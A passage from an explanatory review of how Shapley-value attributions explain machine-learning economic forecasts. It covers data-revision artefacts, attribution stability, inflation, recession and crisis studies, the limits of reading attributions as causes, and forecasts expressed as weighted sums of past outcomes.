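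Suppose the PCE price index is 115 and rises 4% over a year, to 119.6. If the agency changes the reference year in the meantime and divides the whole index by 1.08, it publishes 110.7 instead. An analyst who compares the first release for each month calculates inflation as 110.7/115 − 1, or −3.7%, and then records a revision of +7.7 points to the correct 4%. A later reference year has the opposite effect on real GDP. The same output is a larger number when measured in the dollars of a later year, which buy less, so growth looks too high at first and the revision is negative. Agyekum and Obese's table shows this pattern, with average revisions of +1.4 points for PCE inflation and −1.8 for GDP growth. These are the only two series in the study whose reference year changed, and the only two with very large revisions.

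The size of the revisions is also consistent with this error, which lasts for 12 months after each change of scale. If the scale changes every five years and each change makes inflation look 8 points too low, a fifth of all months are wrong. Even without any real revisions, the revisions would then have an average of 1.6 points and a standard deviation of 3.2, close to the 1.4 and 3.2 in the table.

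A faulty table of revisions would matter little if the forest had received correct inputs. Agyekum and Obese describe those inputs in two ways. In one description, each observation enters at its own first release, which would mix the scales. In the other, all the figures are those available on a single date, which would avoid this problem. Agyekum and Obese chose annual growth rates to avoid breaks in level, but this works only with the second method.

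A rough calculation suggests that the data used by the forest did contain the error. Suppose the target depends only on true PCE inflation, which has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.95 with CPI inflation, and a linear regression uses PCE data with random errors and accurate CPI data. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the mean absolute SHAP value of PCE inflation is 28% lower than with error-free data. If their standard deviation is 3.18 points, it is 95% lower, which matches the fall in the study. The exact match is partly luck, because the correlation is an assumption and a forest is not linear, but small revisions would not easily produce such a large fall.

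The results for the linear models are consistent with this. At the 12-month horizon, a regression on all nine indicators had an error of 2.17 on real-time data and 1.78 on revised data, though the difference was not statistically significant. Models that used neither PCE nor GDP data had almost the same error on both. Extreme false values distort a linear regression more than they distort a forest, which can isolate them with a split.

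Collinearity may also have contributed. CPI and PCE inflation carry nearly the same information, so a small change in the data can shift importance from one to the other. Their scores add up to 0.87 on real-time data and 1.00 on revised data. A forecaster who had grouped them as "current inflation" would have seen little change.

Agyekum and Obese could find out whether the swing was a data error by recomputing each growth rate from two levels of the same vintage and checking whether the swing disappears. Until then, their study is not good evidence that revisions overturn SHAP rankings. Buckmann and Joseph's unemployment study doesn't provide that evidence either, because they explained only forecasts from revised data.

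### China's GDP in two crises

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting*, estimated China's GDP growth for the current quarter from about 20 indicators. They report Shapley values for the full sample and for two crises. These are the results for one of their random forests and for XGBoost with trees:

| Indicator | Forest, 2006–2023 | Forest, 2008–2010 | Forest, 2020–2022 | XGBoost, 2006–2023 | XGBoost, 2008–2010 | XGBoost, 2020–2022 |
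|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Retail sales | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Steel output | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Services survey | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Freight traffic | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

In 2008–2010, the importance rankings were close to those for the full sample. During the pandemic, the two models' rankings diverged. Retail sales became more than twice as important in the random forest but lost most of their importance in XGBoost, while the importance of steel fell almost to zero in the random forest and rose in XGBoost. If the relationships between economic variables had clearly changed in the data, the importances should have moved in the same direction in both models.

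Yang and colleagues describe the rankings as relatively consistent over time, except for freight. They write that freight had a stronger effect in the pandemic because lockdowns disrupted the transport of goods. This is plausible, but their results only partly support it. Freight's importance rose in both XGBoost models, one built from trees and one linear, but fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 in the other five machine-learning models that used the indicators directly.

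The machine-learning models were also much less accurate in the pandemic. Their average forecast had a typical error of 0.22 points from 2014 to 2019 and 2.16 points from 2020 to 2022, so the pandemic columns mostly show what contributed to inaccurate forecasts. Each crisis period has only 12 quarters, so a contribution of 6 points in a single quarter adds 0.5 points to the period's average.

Which of the three causes produced the differences between periods is unclear. The ratio of industrial sales to output is available only from 2012 but has positive Shapley values for 2008–2010, which suggests that the explanations used later information. If they all come from one model fitted to the whole sample, the differences reflect only the indicators' values. If the model changed each quarter, refits and shifts in the economy also contributed. Running one stored model on both crises would separate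 the effect of the indicators' values from the other two causes.

### A temporal consistency index

A forecaster with a hundred indicators can't inspect every chart after every refit. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* (Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral, 2026) proposes a score to help with this, the *Temporal Consistency Index*, which measures how well an indicator's past attributions predict its next one.

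Let $F_t$ be a summary of the indicator's attributions in period $t$, such as the median SHAP value. The index first predicts $F_t$ from earlier periods with a weighted average that favours recent values and allows for a trend. It divides the prediction error by $s$, the median absolute deviation of the series, to get $r_t=(F_t-\hat F_t)/s$. With equal weights, the index over $T$ periods is

$$\text{TCI}=1-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{r_t^2}{\tau^2+r_t^2}.$$

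A value of 1 means the attributions are perfectly predictable. Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1, so one huge jump cannot dominate. The largest terms show when the attributions changed. The user chooses $\tau$, which sets how large an error must be to count heavily.

If the scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 1.5 and 1.6, and the prediction for each is the previous score, the median absolute deviation is 0.1 and the scaled errors are 1, −1, 1, 9 and 1. With $\tau=3$ the terms are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the index is 0.74. The fourth term is large, as it should be, because the score jumps from 0.6 to 1.5. With $\tau=1$ the index for the same series is 0.40, so a value means little unless the analyst also reports $\tau$.

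Ostrowski and colleagues tested the index on simulated data with three input series that alternated between stable and unstable stretches. They trained XGBoost and a neural network to tell the two kinds of stretch apart, then left both models unchanged over nine test windows. Both models stayed accurate throughout. For XGBoost, the attributions of the first input were steady in the stable stretches, apart from small deviations near the end. In the unstable stretches, they jumped every third window, when the simulation returned to the same kind of disturbance. Because the models were fixed, all these changes in the attributions came from new input values.

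The index thus detects a change but not its cause, as Ostrowski and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test it on economic forecasts, where two of its features would matter. Dividing by $s$ removes the units, so an indicator whose contributions vary by 0.001 points can score as badly as one whose contributions vary by a full point. The index also uses the whole series to calculate $s$, including later periods, so a forecaster who wants real-time warnings would have to calculate it from past values only.

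### Structural break or noise?

Economists call a lasting change in the relationships between economic variables a *structural break*. An indicator's SHAP score can change without a structural break and stay the same despite one. In a linear model, the score is the size of the coefficient times the indicator's average distance from its mean. If oil prices become twice as volatile but their effect on inflation stays the same, oil's score doubles. If the effect doubles while oil prices become half as volatile, the score from a correctly refitted model stays the same despite the break.

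Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, concludes that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Rossi therefore advises forecasters to track performance over time instead of testing the coefficients for breaks. The survey cites evidence that the indicators that would have helped predict the recession of 2007–2009 differed from those that help in normal times. Oil prices helped predict share prices in the 1970s but later stopped doing so.

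The first check on a change in an indicator's attribution is whether it exceeds the variation from retraining. If refits with new random seeds on the same data give an indicator's score a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.40 could easily come from retraining alone. With 126 indicators, a test at the 5% level will flag about six at each refit even if nothing has changed. The change should also appear in several kinds of model, which was not the case for retail sales in China.

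A change that passes these checks can still reflect a single episode, as the new slope for past unemployment did in Buckmann and Joseph's linear model. It also takes a long time to confirm a break from outcomes. In the oil example, suppose oil-price growth has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the part of inflation unrelated to oil has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 36 independent monthly observations, the estimated effect of oil has a standard error of about 0.017, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is clearly distinguishable from chance. But annual inflation rates overlap from month to month, and three years contain only three that don't. The standard error is then about 0.058, and the same rise could easily be due to chance.

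Forecasters can sometimes tell that a relationship has changed before the change shows up in the statistics. In April 2020, a Canadian economist who knew about the new benefits could tell that a rise in automated credits no longer meant a growing economy, long before refitting a model could have captured the change. Chinese data suggest that such knowledge helps a lot in a crisis. In Yang and colleagues' comparison for 2020 to 2022, the average forecast of a panel of chief economists had a typical error of 0.51 points, compared with 2.16 for the machine-learning models.

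## What have the explanations said about the economy, and can they be read as causes?

Economists have used Shapley values to explain the inflation of 2021 and to identify which indicators predict recessions and financial crises and which company characteristics predict share returns. These findings describe trained models, and applying them to the economy itself requires further evidence.

### US trend inflation after the pandemic

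Central banks try to separate the lasting part of inflation, called *trend inflation*, from short-lived changes. In standard models the trend moves only through unobserved random shocks, so economists cannot trace its movements to particular economic conditions. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, instead uses neural networks to estimate the trend's movements from 122 monthly US indicators. It estimates both a *current trend*, the persistent part of today's inflation, and a *forward-looking trend*, the level that best predicts inflation over the next year.

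*Deep-π* calculates Shapley values for nine groups of indicators, setting the groups left out of each combination to their sample medians. Nine groups make only 512 combinations, so the Shapley values are exact. Each month's trend is a weighted average of the movements the network computes, and applying the same weights to the groups' monthly Shapley values gives their contributions to the trend.

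After the pandemic the trends rose by between 4.9 and 5.6 percentage points, to their highest level since 1981. The labour market accounted for 41 to 52% of the rise in the current trend between January 2019 and its peak. Prices, including energy and commodity prices, contributed at most 0.7 percentage points to any trend.

The forward-looking trend reached its highest point in March 2021, and the current trend followed eight to twelve months later. Real activity, employment, and money and credit accounted for the earlier rise, but one of Montes-Galdón's two network designs attributed it mainly to the recovery of activity and jobs, and the other to the surge in money and credit in 2020. An economist who blames an overheated labour market for the inflation could cite the first design, and one who blames money growth could cite the second. Montes-Galdón treats the difference as model uncertainty.

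Supply shocks may have been important even though prices contributed little. A shortage of parts can reduce production and employment as well as raise prices, so its effect on the trend may be spread over several groups. Shapley values divide the trend among data series but do not identify the events that moved those series.

Montes-Galdón also re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only the data up to that month. In early 2021 the model's estimate of the forward-looking trend was almost 4%, while professional forecasters predicted 2.0% inflation for the following year. Actual inflation was 7.3%. The early estimate was right about the direction but far below the peak of 6.7% or more that the model shows in hindsight. Over the whole period, the model forecast better than the standard trend model and a random walk, and about as well as an autoregression.

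The professional forecasters predicted the fall in inflation better than the model did. The model had learned in 2021 that inflation rises after the labour market tightens, but this link was weaker in 2022, and the estimated trend came down only as monthly inflation fell. We can't tell from the attributions whether tight labour markets were never the main cause of the inflation, or were the main cause but were offset by something else in 2022.

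### A Phillips curve for Canada

The labour market plays a much smaller part in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, the Canadian study from July 2026. It explains an XGBoost model that forecasts annual inflation one month ahead from twelve lags each of inflation and unemployment, plus the calendar month. The latest inflation rate has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.57, while no single lag of unemployment has a value above about 0.05.

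Much of this gap is arithmetic, because next month's annual inflation rate shares eleven of its twelve monthly price changes with the current one. The latest rate is therefore bound to be a strong predictor. The comparison also splits unemployment into twelve inputs, which together could contribute considerably more than any one lag.

The study's main finding is that the curve relating unemployment to the inflation forecast is nearly flat between unemployment rates of about 5% and 6.5%, and slopes downward at higher rates. Unemployment above 10% lowers the forecast by 0.25 to 0.30 points. Earlier US research found the opposite shape, with the steepest slope at low unemployment.

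Canadian unemployment exceeded 10% only during the acute phase of the pandemic in 2020, so the steep part of the curve is based on only a few months of data. A random forest produced a similar curve, but it was trained on data from the same months. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* acknowledges this weakness and states that the curve is not a causal estimate.

Another problem is that the study explains the one-month XGBoost model, which forecast less accurately than ARIMA, a linear model that uses only past inflation. XGBoost's typical error in the walk-forward test was 0.92 points, almost twice ARIMA's 0.49. At twelve months ahead, XGBoost was far better, with an error of 0.94 compared with 3.32. The study also calculates the explanations on the 159 months used to train the one-month model, where it accounts for 99.9% of the variation in inflation. SHAP values from the twelve-month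 walk-forward forecasts would show more about what unemployment adds.

### Recessions and financial crises

The slope of the *yield curve*, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, is a traditional warning sign of recession. A recession often follows when the gap is close to zero (a flat curve) or negative (an inverted curve). Chung (2023), in *Inside the black box*, examined this and 24 other indicators with neural networks that forecast US recessions, using the data vintages available at the time of each forecast.

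Share prices, GDP and housing investment ranked high for forecasts up to three months ahead. The yield curve and producer prices became more prominent for forecasts of six months or more. These rankings come from a *gated recurrent unit*, a network that reads the months in sequence and carries information forward. Chung compared them with the SHAP rankings from a ridge logit, which is a linear model, and found almost no relation, with rank correlations between −0.24 and 0.10 depending on the horizon.

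Differences in accuracy could justify preferring one ranking, but which model is more accurate depends on the horizon. The test period, from November 2006 to October 2021, contains 20 recession months. At twelve months ahead, Chung's accuracy figures imply that the network identified 14 of them with four false alarms, while the linear model identified 10 with 26 false alarms. At six months, the network identified only eight, with 17 false alarms, and the linear model did better. Eighteen of the 20 months belong to a single recession, so even the twelve-month result is weak evidence about recessions in general.

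Chung sees the network's response to the yield curve as support for the traditional view, because a higher value lowers the predicted risk of recession. However, the network's input is the monthly change in the curve's slope, while the traditional signal is the slope's level, and a curve can steepen while still inverted.

Financial crises are rarer than recessions, so researchers need more countries and longer histories to study them. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) used annual data for 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016 to predict crises one to two years ahead. When set to catch 80% of the pre-crisis observations, its best model, a variant of the random forest, raised false alarms in 18% of the non-crisis observations, compared with 31% for logistic regression, the usual linear method.

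Four of the twelve indicators accounted for 63% of the Shapley contributions in this model:

| Indicator | Share of contributions | Direction that raises the predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Global yield curve slope | 23% | Flat or inverted |
| Global credit growth | 18% | High |
| Domestic yield curve slope | 11% | Flat or inverted |
| Domestic credit growth | 11% | High |

The same four predictors ranked highest in all five models that Bluwstein and colleagues compared, including logistic regression. In the best model, sustained credit growth adds little to the predicted risk below about 3% a year, but the risk rises sharply when growth is well above that rate. Strong domestic credit growth also raises the predicted risk more when the global yield curve is flat or inverted.

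These results come from cross-validation, which trains the models on random parts of the whole period, so they predict some crises from later ones. When Bluwstein and colleagues trained the models only on earlier years, the differences in accuracy between them were no longer statistically significant. Global credit growth was the most important indicator only in the 2007–2008 crisis, so its high rank depends heavily on one worldwide event.

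### Stock returns

Studies of share returns suggest that the importance of an indicator depends on market conditions. García-García and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Nakagawa and colleagues trained a neural network on company characteristics such as risk, size and value (how cheap a share is relative to the company's accounts). They divided the network's predictions among these inputs by passing them backwards through the layers. Each input's influence varied, whereas linear correlations had suggested it was constant. For example, value could raise predicted returns in a recovery, but lose its influence or lower predicted returns in a liquidity crisis.

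García-García and colleagues also report a 2022 study by Freeborough, in which past prices influenced forecasts for cryptoassets and traditional markets much more than trading volume did. In the portfolio study by Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, trading volume hardly changed the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which is consistent with Freeborough's result.

### Where the findings agree

The yield curve matters for predictions about a year ahead in both the recession study and the crisis study, which fits decades of earlier research with linear models. Recent inflation is among the most important inputs in both the Canadian model and Agyekum and Obese's US forests. Share prices help predict recessions a few months ahead and, in Buckmann and Joseph's study, unemployment a year ahead. But they contributed only 4% to the crisis predictions.

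The two studies have conflicting findings on the labour market, but their models differ so much that both could be right. Montes-Galdón explained a slow-moving trend with dozens of indicators over 55 years, while the Canadian study explained next month's inflation with two series over 14 years.

Agreement between studies is weak evidence about causes. An inverted yield curve can come before recessions because investors who expect a recession and a cut in interest rates buy long-term bonds in advance. The curve would then be a good predictor in different models even if it had no effect on the economy.

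### A policy rate with the wrong sign

An accurate model and a faithful attribution can show that an indicator helped to predict inflation. To say that the indicator drives inflation, an economist also needs to know what would happen if it changed and the other causes stayed the same. García-García and colleagues illustrate the difference with police and crime. A city may send more police to areas with more crime, so a model can correctly predict crime from police numbers, but withdrawing the police would not reduce crime.

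Interest rates raise the same problem. Let $p$ be inflationary pressure, measured as the number of points by which next year's inflation would exceed 2% if the central bank kept its policy rate at a neutral level. Let $r$ be the distance of the policy rate from that neutral level, in percentage points. Each point of $r$ lowers inflation by half a point:

$$\pi=2+p-0.5\,r.$$

The central bank observes the pressure and moves the rate one for one with it, so $r=p$. A forecaster who observes the rate but not the pressure has data in which $\pi=2+r-0.5r=2+0.5r$. Any model that fits these data well will predict higher inflation when the rate is higher.

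Suppose that $p$ and $r$ are both 2 and that $r$ averages zero. The model correctly forecasts 3% inflation, and the SHAP value of the policy rate is +1.0. A committee that read this value as a causal effect would cut the rate to neutral and expect inflation of 2%. Inflation would instead be 4%, because the pressure would remain and nothing would counteract it.

#### Omitted variables

The model goes wrong because it lacks $p$, an *omitted variable* that affects both the policy rate and inflation. Adding an imperfect measure of $p$ helps only partly. Suppose the bank sometimes departs from its rule, so that $r=p+e$, where $p$ has variance 1 and the random departure $e$ has variance 0.25. A linear model that uses only the rate gives it a coefficient of +0.30. If the forecaster adds a survey that measures $p$ with an error variance of 0.25, the coefficient becomes −0.06, which has the right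 sign but is only about a ninth of the true size.

Even 122 indicators may leave out something important. By 2021 many US households had received government support payments. If these raised spending, employment, bank deposits and inflation together, their effect on inflation could appear in the network's explanation as a contribution from employment or money. We don't know whether this happened, and a larger contribution from employment would not tell us.

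#### Significance is not identification

The Shapley regression, which tests whether an indicator's contributions match the outcomes, doesn't detect the problem. In the example with $r=p$, regressing inflation on the SHAP values of the policy rate gives a coefficient of exactly 1, the ideal result. With enough data, this coefficient would be highly significant, and the share coefficient would be positive.

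Joseph designed the test to be identical to ordinary regression inference when the model is linear. Economists do not treat a significant regression coefficient as proof of a cause, and the same caution applies when a neural network replaces the linear equation.

A likely real example comes from Buckmann and Joseph's unemployment study, where the Treasury bill rate, which closely follows the Federal Reserve's policy rate, has a highly significant share coefficient of −0.062 in the boosting model. The negative sign means that rising interest rates went with lower unemployment a year later, although central banks raise rates to cool the economy. A plausible explanation is that the Federal Reserve tends to raise rates when the economy is strong. The indicator is useful for forecasting, but its coefficient doesn't show that higher rates create jobs.

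Economists use *identification* to mean separating a causal effect from the other reasons two variables move together. In the example, identification is possible because the random departures $e$ are unrelated to inflationary pressure. Regressing inflation on $e$ alone therefore gives the true effect, −0.5. In practice, economists look for similar variation, such as the part of an interest-rate decision that surprised financial markets, and have to argue that it is unrelated to other causes of inflation. That argument rests on knowledge of how the decisions were made, which a more flexible model or a better attribution method cannot replace.

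#### What happens when policy changes

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy, because people adapt their behaviour to it. This is known as the *Lucas critique*. The example shows a simple version. If the bank raises its rate by $k$ points for each point of pressure, the data follow $\pi=2+(1/k-0.5)\,r$, so the model learns a different coefficient under each rule:

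| Rate rise per point of pressure | Coefficient the model learns | True effect of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.50 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | +0.50 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | +0.17 | −0.5 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the bank offsets all the pressure and inflation is always 2%. The policy rate then has a SHAP value of zero even though it keeps inflation stable. A forecaster who saw the rate's importance fall over the years might conclude that monetary policy had become less effective, when the bank had actually become better at using it. Lucas's point goes further, because the pressure itself may change. If workers and firms expect the bank to respond strongly, they may seek smaller wage and price rises.

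Bluwstein and colleagues also note that their model doesn't account for measures governments may have used to prevent a crisis, so some of its false alarms may have been correct warnings of dangers that policy averted. If regulators began to respond to every credit boom by requiring banks to hold more capital, and this worked, credit booms would stop predicting crises. Credit growth would then have little importance in a model trained on the new data, and a regulator who relaxed the rules for that reason could bring the danger back.

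Similarly, investors can trade on published patterns in share returns until the patterns fade, which may have happened in the portfolio study.

### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Two variants of the Shapley value use knowledge about causes. *Causal Shapley Values*, by Heskes and colleagues, changes the payoff of a group of indicators to

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The *do* means that someone sets the indicators in $S$ to their current values, whereas in conditional SHAP an analyst only observes them. For example, observing a high policy rate suggests that inflationary pressure is high, but setting a high rate leaves the pressure as it was.

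Ordinary Shapley values average over all orders in which the indicators can join. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives up their symmetry by allowing the average to include only orders in which known causes come before their effects. The analyst can also reverse this order to favour immediate causes over root causes.

Suppose the forecaster can now observe $p$ and the model has learned the correct equation, $f=2+p-0.5r$. The bank follows $r=p+e$ with the variances given above, and this month $p$ and $r$ are again both 2. The forecast is 3.0 and the baseline is 2.0, which leaves one point to divide:

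| Method | Inflationary pressure | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Conditional SHAP | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Causal Shapley values | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values, pressure first | +1.0 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP gives the policy rate a positive value even though its effect in the model is negative. An analyst who knows only that the rate is 2 expects the pressure to be 1.6, and so expects a forecast of 2.6, above the baseline. If someone sets the rate to 2, the expected pressure stays at zero and the expected forecast is 1.0, below the baseline, so the causal value is negative.

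Causal Shapley values also separate direct from indirect effects. The pressure's +1.5 consists of a direct effect of +2.0 and an indirect effect of −0.5, which arises because the bank responds to pressure by raising the rate. The asymmetric method attributes the bank's whole response to the pressure, so the policy rate would get a nonzero value only if the bank departed from its usual rule.

#### The graph they need

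Both methods depend on a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the data alone may not determine it. Take the earlier model whose forecast equals industrial production and ignores employment. The two indicators have a correlation of 0.9, and both are 1 this month. Marginal SHAP gives employment no credit. The other methods give it the following amounts, with the rest of the one-point forecast going to production:

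| Assumed link | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment drives production | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Production drives employment | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumer demand drives both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Each drives the other | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The data and the model are the same in every row. An analyst who assumes that employment drives production can report that employment explains 90% of the forecast, while one who assumes the opposite can report that it explains none. Heskes and colleagues criticise the asymmetric method for the result in the third row, where it credits employment even though changing employment would affect neither production nor the forecast.

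The analyst does not need to know every causal link between the indicators. In the software by Jullum and colleagues, the user sorts the indicators into groups and puts the groups in causal order, but leaves the order within each group open. For causal Shapley values, the user must also state whether hidden common causes affect each group. Asymmetric Shapley values require less causal knowledge. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that an analyst who knows only one root cause can put it first and average over all orders of the other indicators.

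A wrong assumption can still change the result a great deal. Heskes and colleagues describe a model that predicts 1 if exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs is "yes", and 0 otherwise. When it predicts 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst places one input before the other in the causal order, the asymmetric Shapley values are 0 and 1/2, even if the assumed causal link has zero strength.

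Causal graphs of the macroeconomy are especially hard to draw because the central bank and the economy react to each other, and both react to expectations. *Methodological Insights into Structural Causal Modelling and Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting for Economic Indicators* (2025) uses a graph that earlier researchers estimated from quarterly US data for 1970 to 2021. Within a quarter, economic growth affects inflation, both affect GDP, and GDP and inflation affect unemployment. The graph leaves out the policy rate and has no arrow from unemployment to inflation, though an economist who accepts the Phillips curve would expect one. Causal Shapley values based on this graph would reflect both omissions.

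Well-documented applications of either method to macroeconomic forecasts are hard to find. Heskes and colleagues illustrate their method with bicycle rentals, which depend on season and temperature. García-García and colleagues describe a hypothetical model of consumer spending in which a tax cut could get credit for the income it creates.

García-García and colleagues also write that causal Shapley values ensure that an indicator's credit reflects its causal influence and not a spurious correlation. This is true only of its influence on the *forecast*. In the original example, the model uses only the policy rate and has learned $2+0.5r$, so setting the rate to 2 raises the forecast by one point. The causal Shapley value is therefore +1.0, the same misleading number as before, even if the analyst has drawn the correct causal graph. The method accounts for causal links among the indicators,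 but it does not correct the model's link between the indicators and inflation.

### Attributions as hypotheses and as checks

Many researchers make more modest claims for their attributions. *Forecasting Inflation in Tunisia Using Machine Learning Methods* (Brahem, 2026), by an economist at the country's central bank, treats SHAP values as an exploratory tool. Bluwstein and colleagues say their analysis does not necessarily show that credit growth and the yield curve cause crises. They describe both as signs that a country has become more vulnerable, which may be enough for a regulator deciding where to look more closely.

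Bluwstein and colleagues' work on the yield curve shows how an attribution can lead to a hypothesis that researchers then test. The curve ranked high in every model, but it might only have been predicting the recessions that often accompany crises. They therefore used logistic regression to examine crises without a recession in the same year or the two years before. The domestic slope still predicted these crises, but the global slope no longer did so reliably. This suggests that much of the global slope's importance came from predicting recessions, though the test had only 26 pre-crisis observations.

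They then compared two explanations for why the domestic slope matters. A flat curve squeezes banks' profits, because banks borrow at short-term rates and lend at long-term ones. It may also push investors into riskier assets in search of higher returns, mainly when interest rates are low. In the data, an inverted curve was more dangerous when nominal rates were low, which supports the second explanation. The test does not identify a causal effect, since low rates may coincide with other risks. But it rules out some explanations, and the researchers might not have examined the yield curve so closely if the models had not ranked it so high.

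Attributions can also expose a model's weaknesses without being read as causes. The SHAP curve for Canada showed that the model's response to high unemployment came from a few pandemic months, so a forecaster should distrust its predictions if unemployment rises above 10% again. Similarly, if the policy rate makes a positive contribution in an inflation model, the forecaster can keep using the model while the central bank behaves as it did in the training years, but should not use it to estimate what a rate rise would do.

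## Are there other ways to explain the same forecast?

A forecaster can work out how much each earlier date contributed to a forecast, instead of dividing the forecast among indicators. They can also build economic theory into the model before training it, or change several inputs together and see how the forecast responds.

### Forecasts as weighted sums of past outcomes

Economists often argue by historical analogy, for example over whether 2021 resembled the 1970s. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, show that forecasts from many models can be explained in a similar way. Each forecast is a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training sample, so an analyst can attribute it to earlier episodes instead of indicators.

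The weights are easiest to derive for a linear regression. Let $X$ contain the indicators' values on $N$ past dates, with a column of ones for the intercept, and let $y$ contain the outcomes. If $x$ holds today's values, the forecast is

$$\hat y = x\,(X'X)^{-1}X'\,y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,y_i .$$

Multiplying the last three factors first gives the usual coefficients. Multiplying the first three gives one weight for each past date. The forecast is the same either way. With a single indicator, the weights are

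$$w_i=\frac1N+\frac{(x-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}.$$

A past date gets a large weight if the indicator was far from its average then, and on the same side as today. If the indicator was on the other side, the weight is below $1/N$ and can be negative.

Suppose a regression forecasts the change in unemployment over the next year from the growth of industrial production. It has four years of training data, and production is now falling by 2%:

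| Past year | Production growth (%) | Later change in unemployment | Weight | Weight × outcome | Same, with weight minus 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +2.0 | 0.55 | +1.10 | +0.60 |
| B | −1 | +0.4 | 0.35 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| C | +1 | −0.4 | 0.15 | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| D | +3 | −0.8 | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| **Total** | | | **1.00** | **+1.22** | **+0.92** |

The forecast is a rise of 1.22 points, of which 1.10 comes from year A. Unemployment fell in year D, a boom year, but the year's negative weight turns that fall into a small addition to the forecast. A boom year can add to the forecast of a slump because the regression is based on the assumption that a drop in production has the opposite effect of a rise.

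SHAP would give a baseline of 0.30, the average outcome, plus 0.92 for production. The last column of the table divides that 0.92 among the four years. An analyst can do the same for a linear regression with many indicators, using a table with a row for each indicator and a column for each past date. Each row adds up to that indicator's SHAP value.

#### Forests, boosting and neural networks

For a random forest, the analyst finds the end point that the current month reaches in each tree, splits a weight of one equally among the training months at that end point, and averages each training month's weights over all trees. If the current month shares an end point with 5 training months in one tree and 10 in another, a training month in both groups gets weights of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15 on average. The weights are never negative and always add up to one.

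For gradient boosting, the analyst needs Geertsema and Lu's 2023 algorithm, which traces the errors fitted by the later trees back to the original outcomes. For a neural network, the analyst runs a ridge regression on the outputs that enter the final weighted sum, choosing the penalty so that the regression's forecasts match the network's. The analyst then computes the weights from that regression. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that the match is always better than 99% and that the calculation takes less than two seconds.

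In a linear regression, a weight of 0.55 also means that the forecast would be 0.55 points higher if that year's outcome had been one point higher. This does not hold for forests or neural networks, because a different outcome would also have changed the splits or layers learned in training. A forecaster still has to retrain a forest to find out what it would have forecast without the 2008 crisis in its data.

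#### Measuring a forecast like an investment portfolio

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues treat the weights as a portfolio of past dates and summarise them with measures borrowed from finance. *Concentration* is the share of the total absolute weight held by the largest 5% of weights. *Leverage* is the sum of the weights, and a sum above one amplifies past outcomes. The *short position* is the sum of the negative weights. *Turnover* adds up how much the weights change from one forecast to the next.

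They trained several models on US data from 1961 to 2019 and forecast inflation one quarter ahead until early 2024. The table shows the measures for the third quarter of 2020, just after the first lockdowns, with turnover for the whole test period:

| Model | Concentration | Leverage | Short position | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0 | 13 |
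| Neural network | 0.35 | 3.18 | −0.13 | 16 |
| Ridge regression | 0.16 | 1.00 | −5.27 | 98 |
| Autoregression with principal components | 0.16 | 1.00 | −18.78 | 265 |

The last two models are linear, and economists can list their coefficients, but their forecasts are the hardest to describe as historical analogies. The autoregression's positive weights total almost 20 and nearly cancel its negative weights, which total almost 19, whereas in the forest about a dozen quarters hold half of the weight.

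#### Which episodes the models used

Inflation in that quarter was 4.5%. Every model forecast less, some as low as −5%. The neural network gave the first quarter of 2009 a weight of more than 0.20 and the last quarter of 2001 a weight of almost 0.10, and its leverage of 3.18 increased the error. Ridge regression treated early 2020 as the opposite of the late 1970s, which also lowered its forecast.

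For the first quarter of 2021, the forest, boosting and the neural network weighted past dates fairly evenly and forecast about 3.6%, the average of the training sample. Actual inflation was 4%. Only kernel ridge regression, which forecasts from the similarity between dates, and a neural network with separate parts for different causes of inflation matched the quarter to the 1970s. The kernel ridge forecast was too high. A quarter later, the network with separate parts correctly forecast about 5%, while the standard network's forecast was 7.5 points too low because it gave the 1970s almost no weight.

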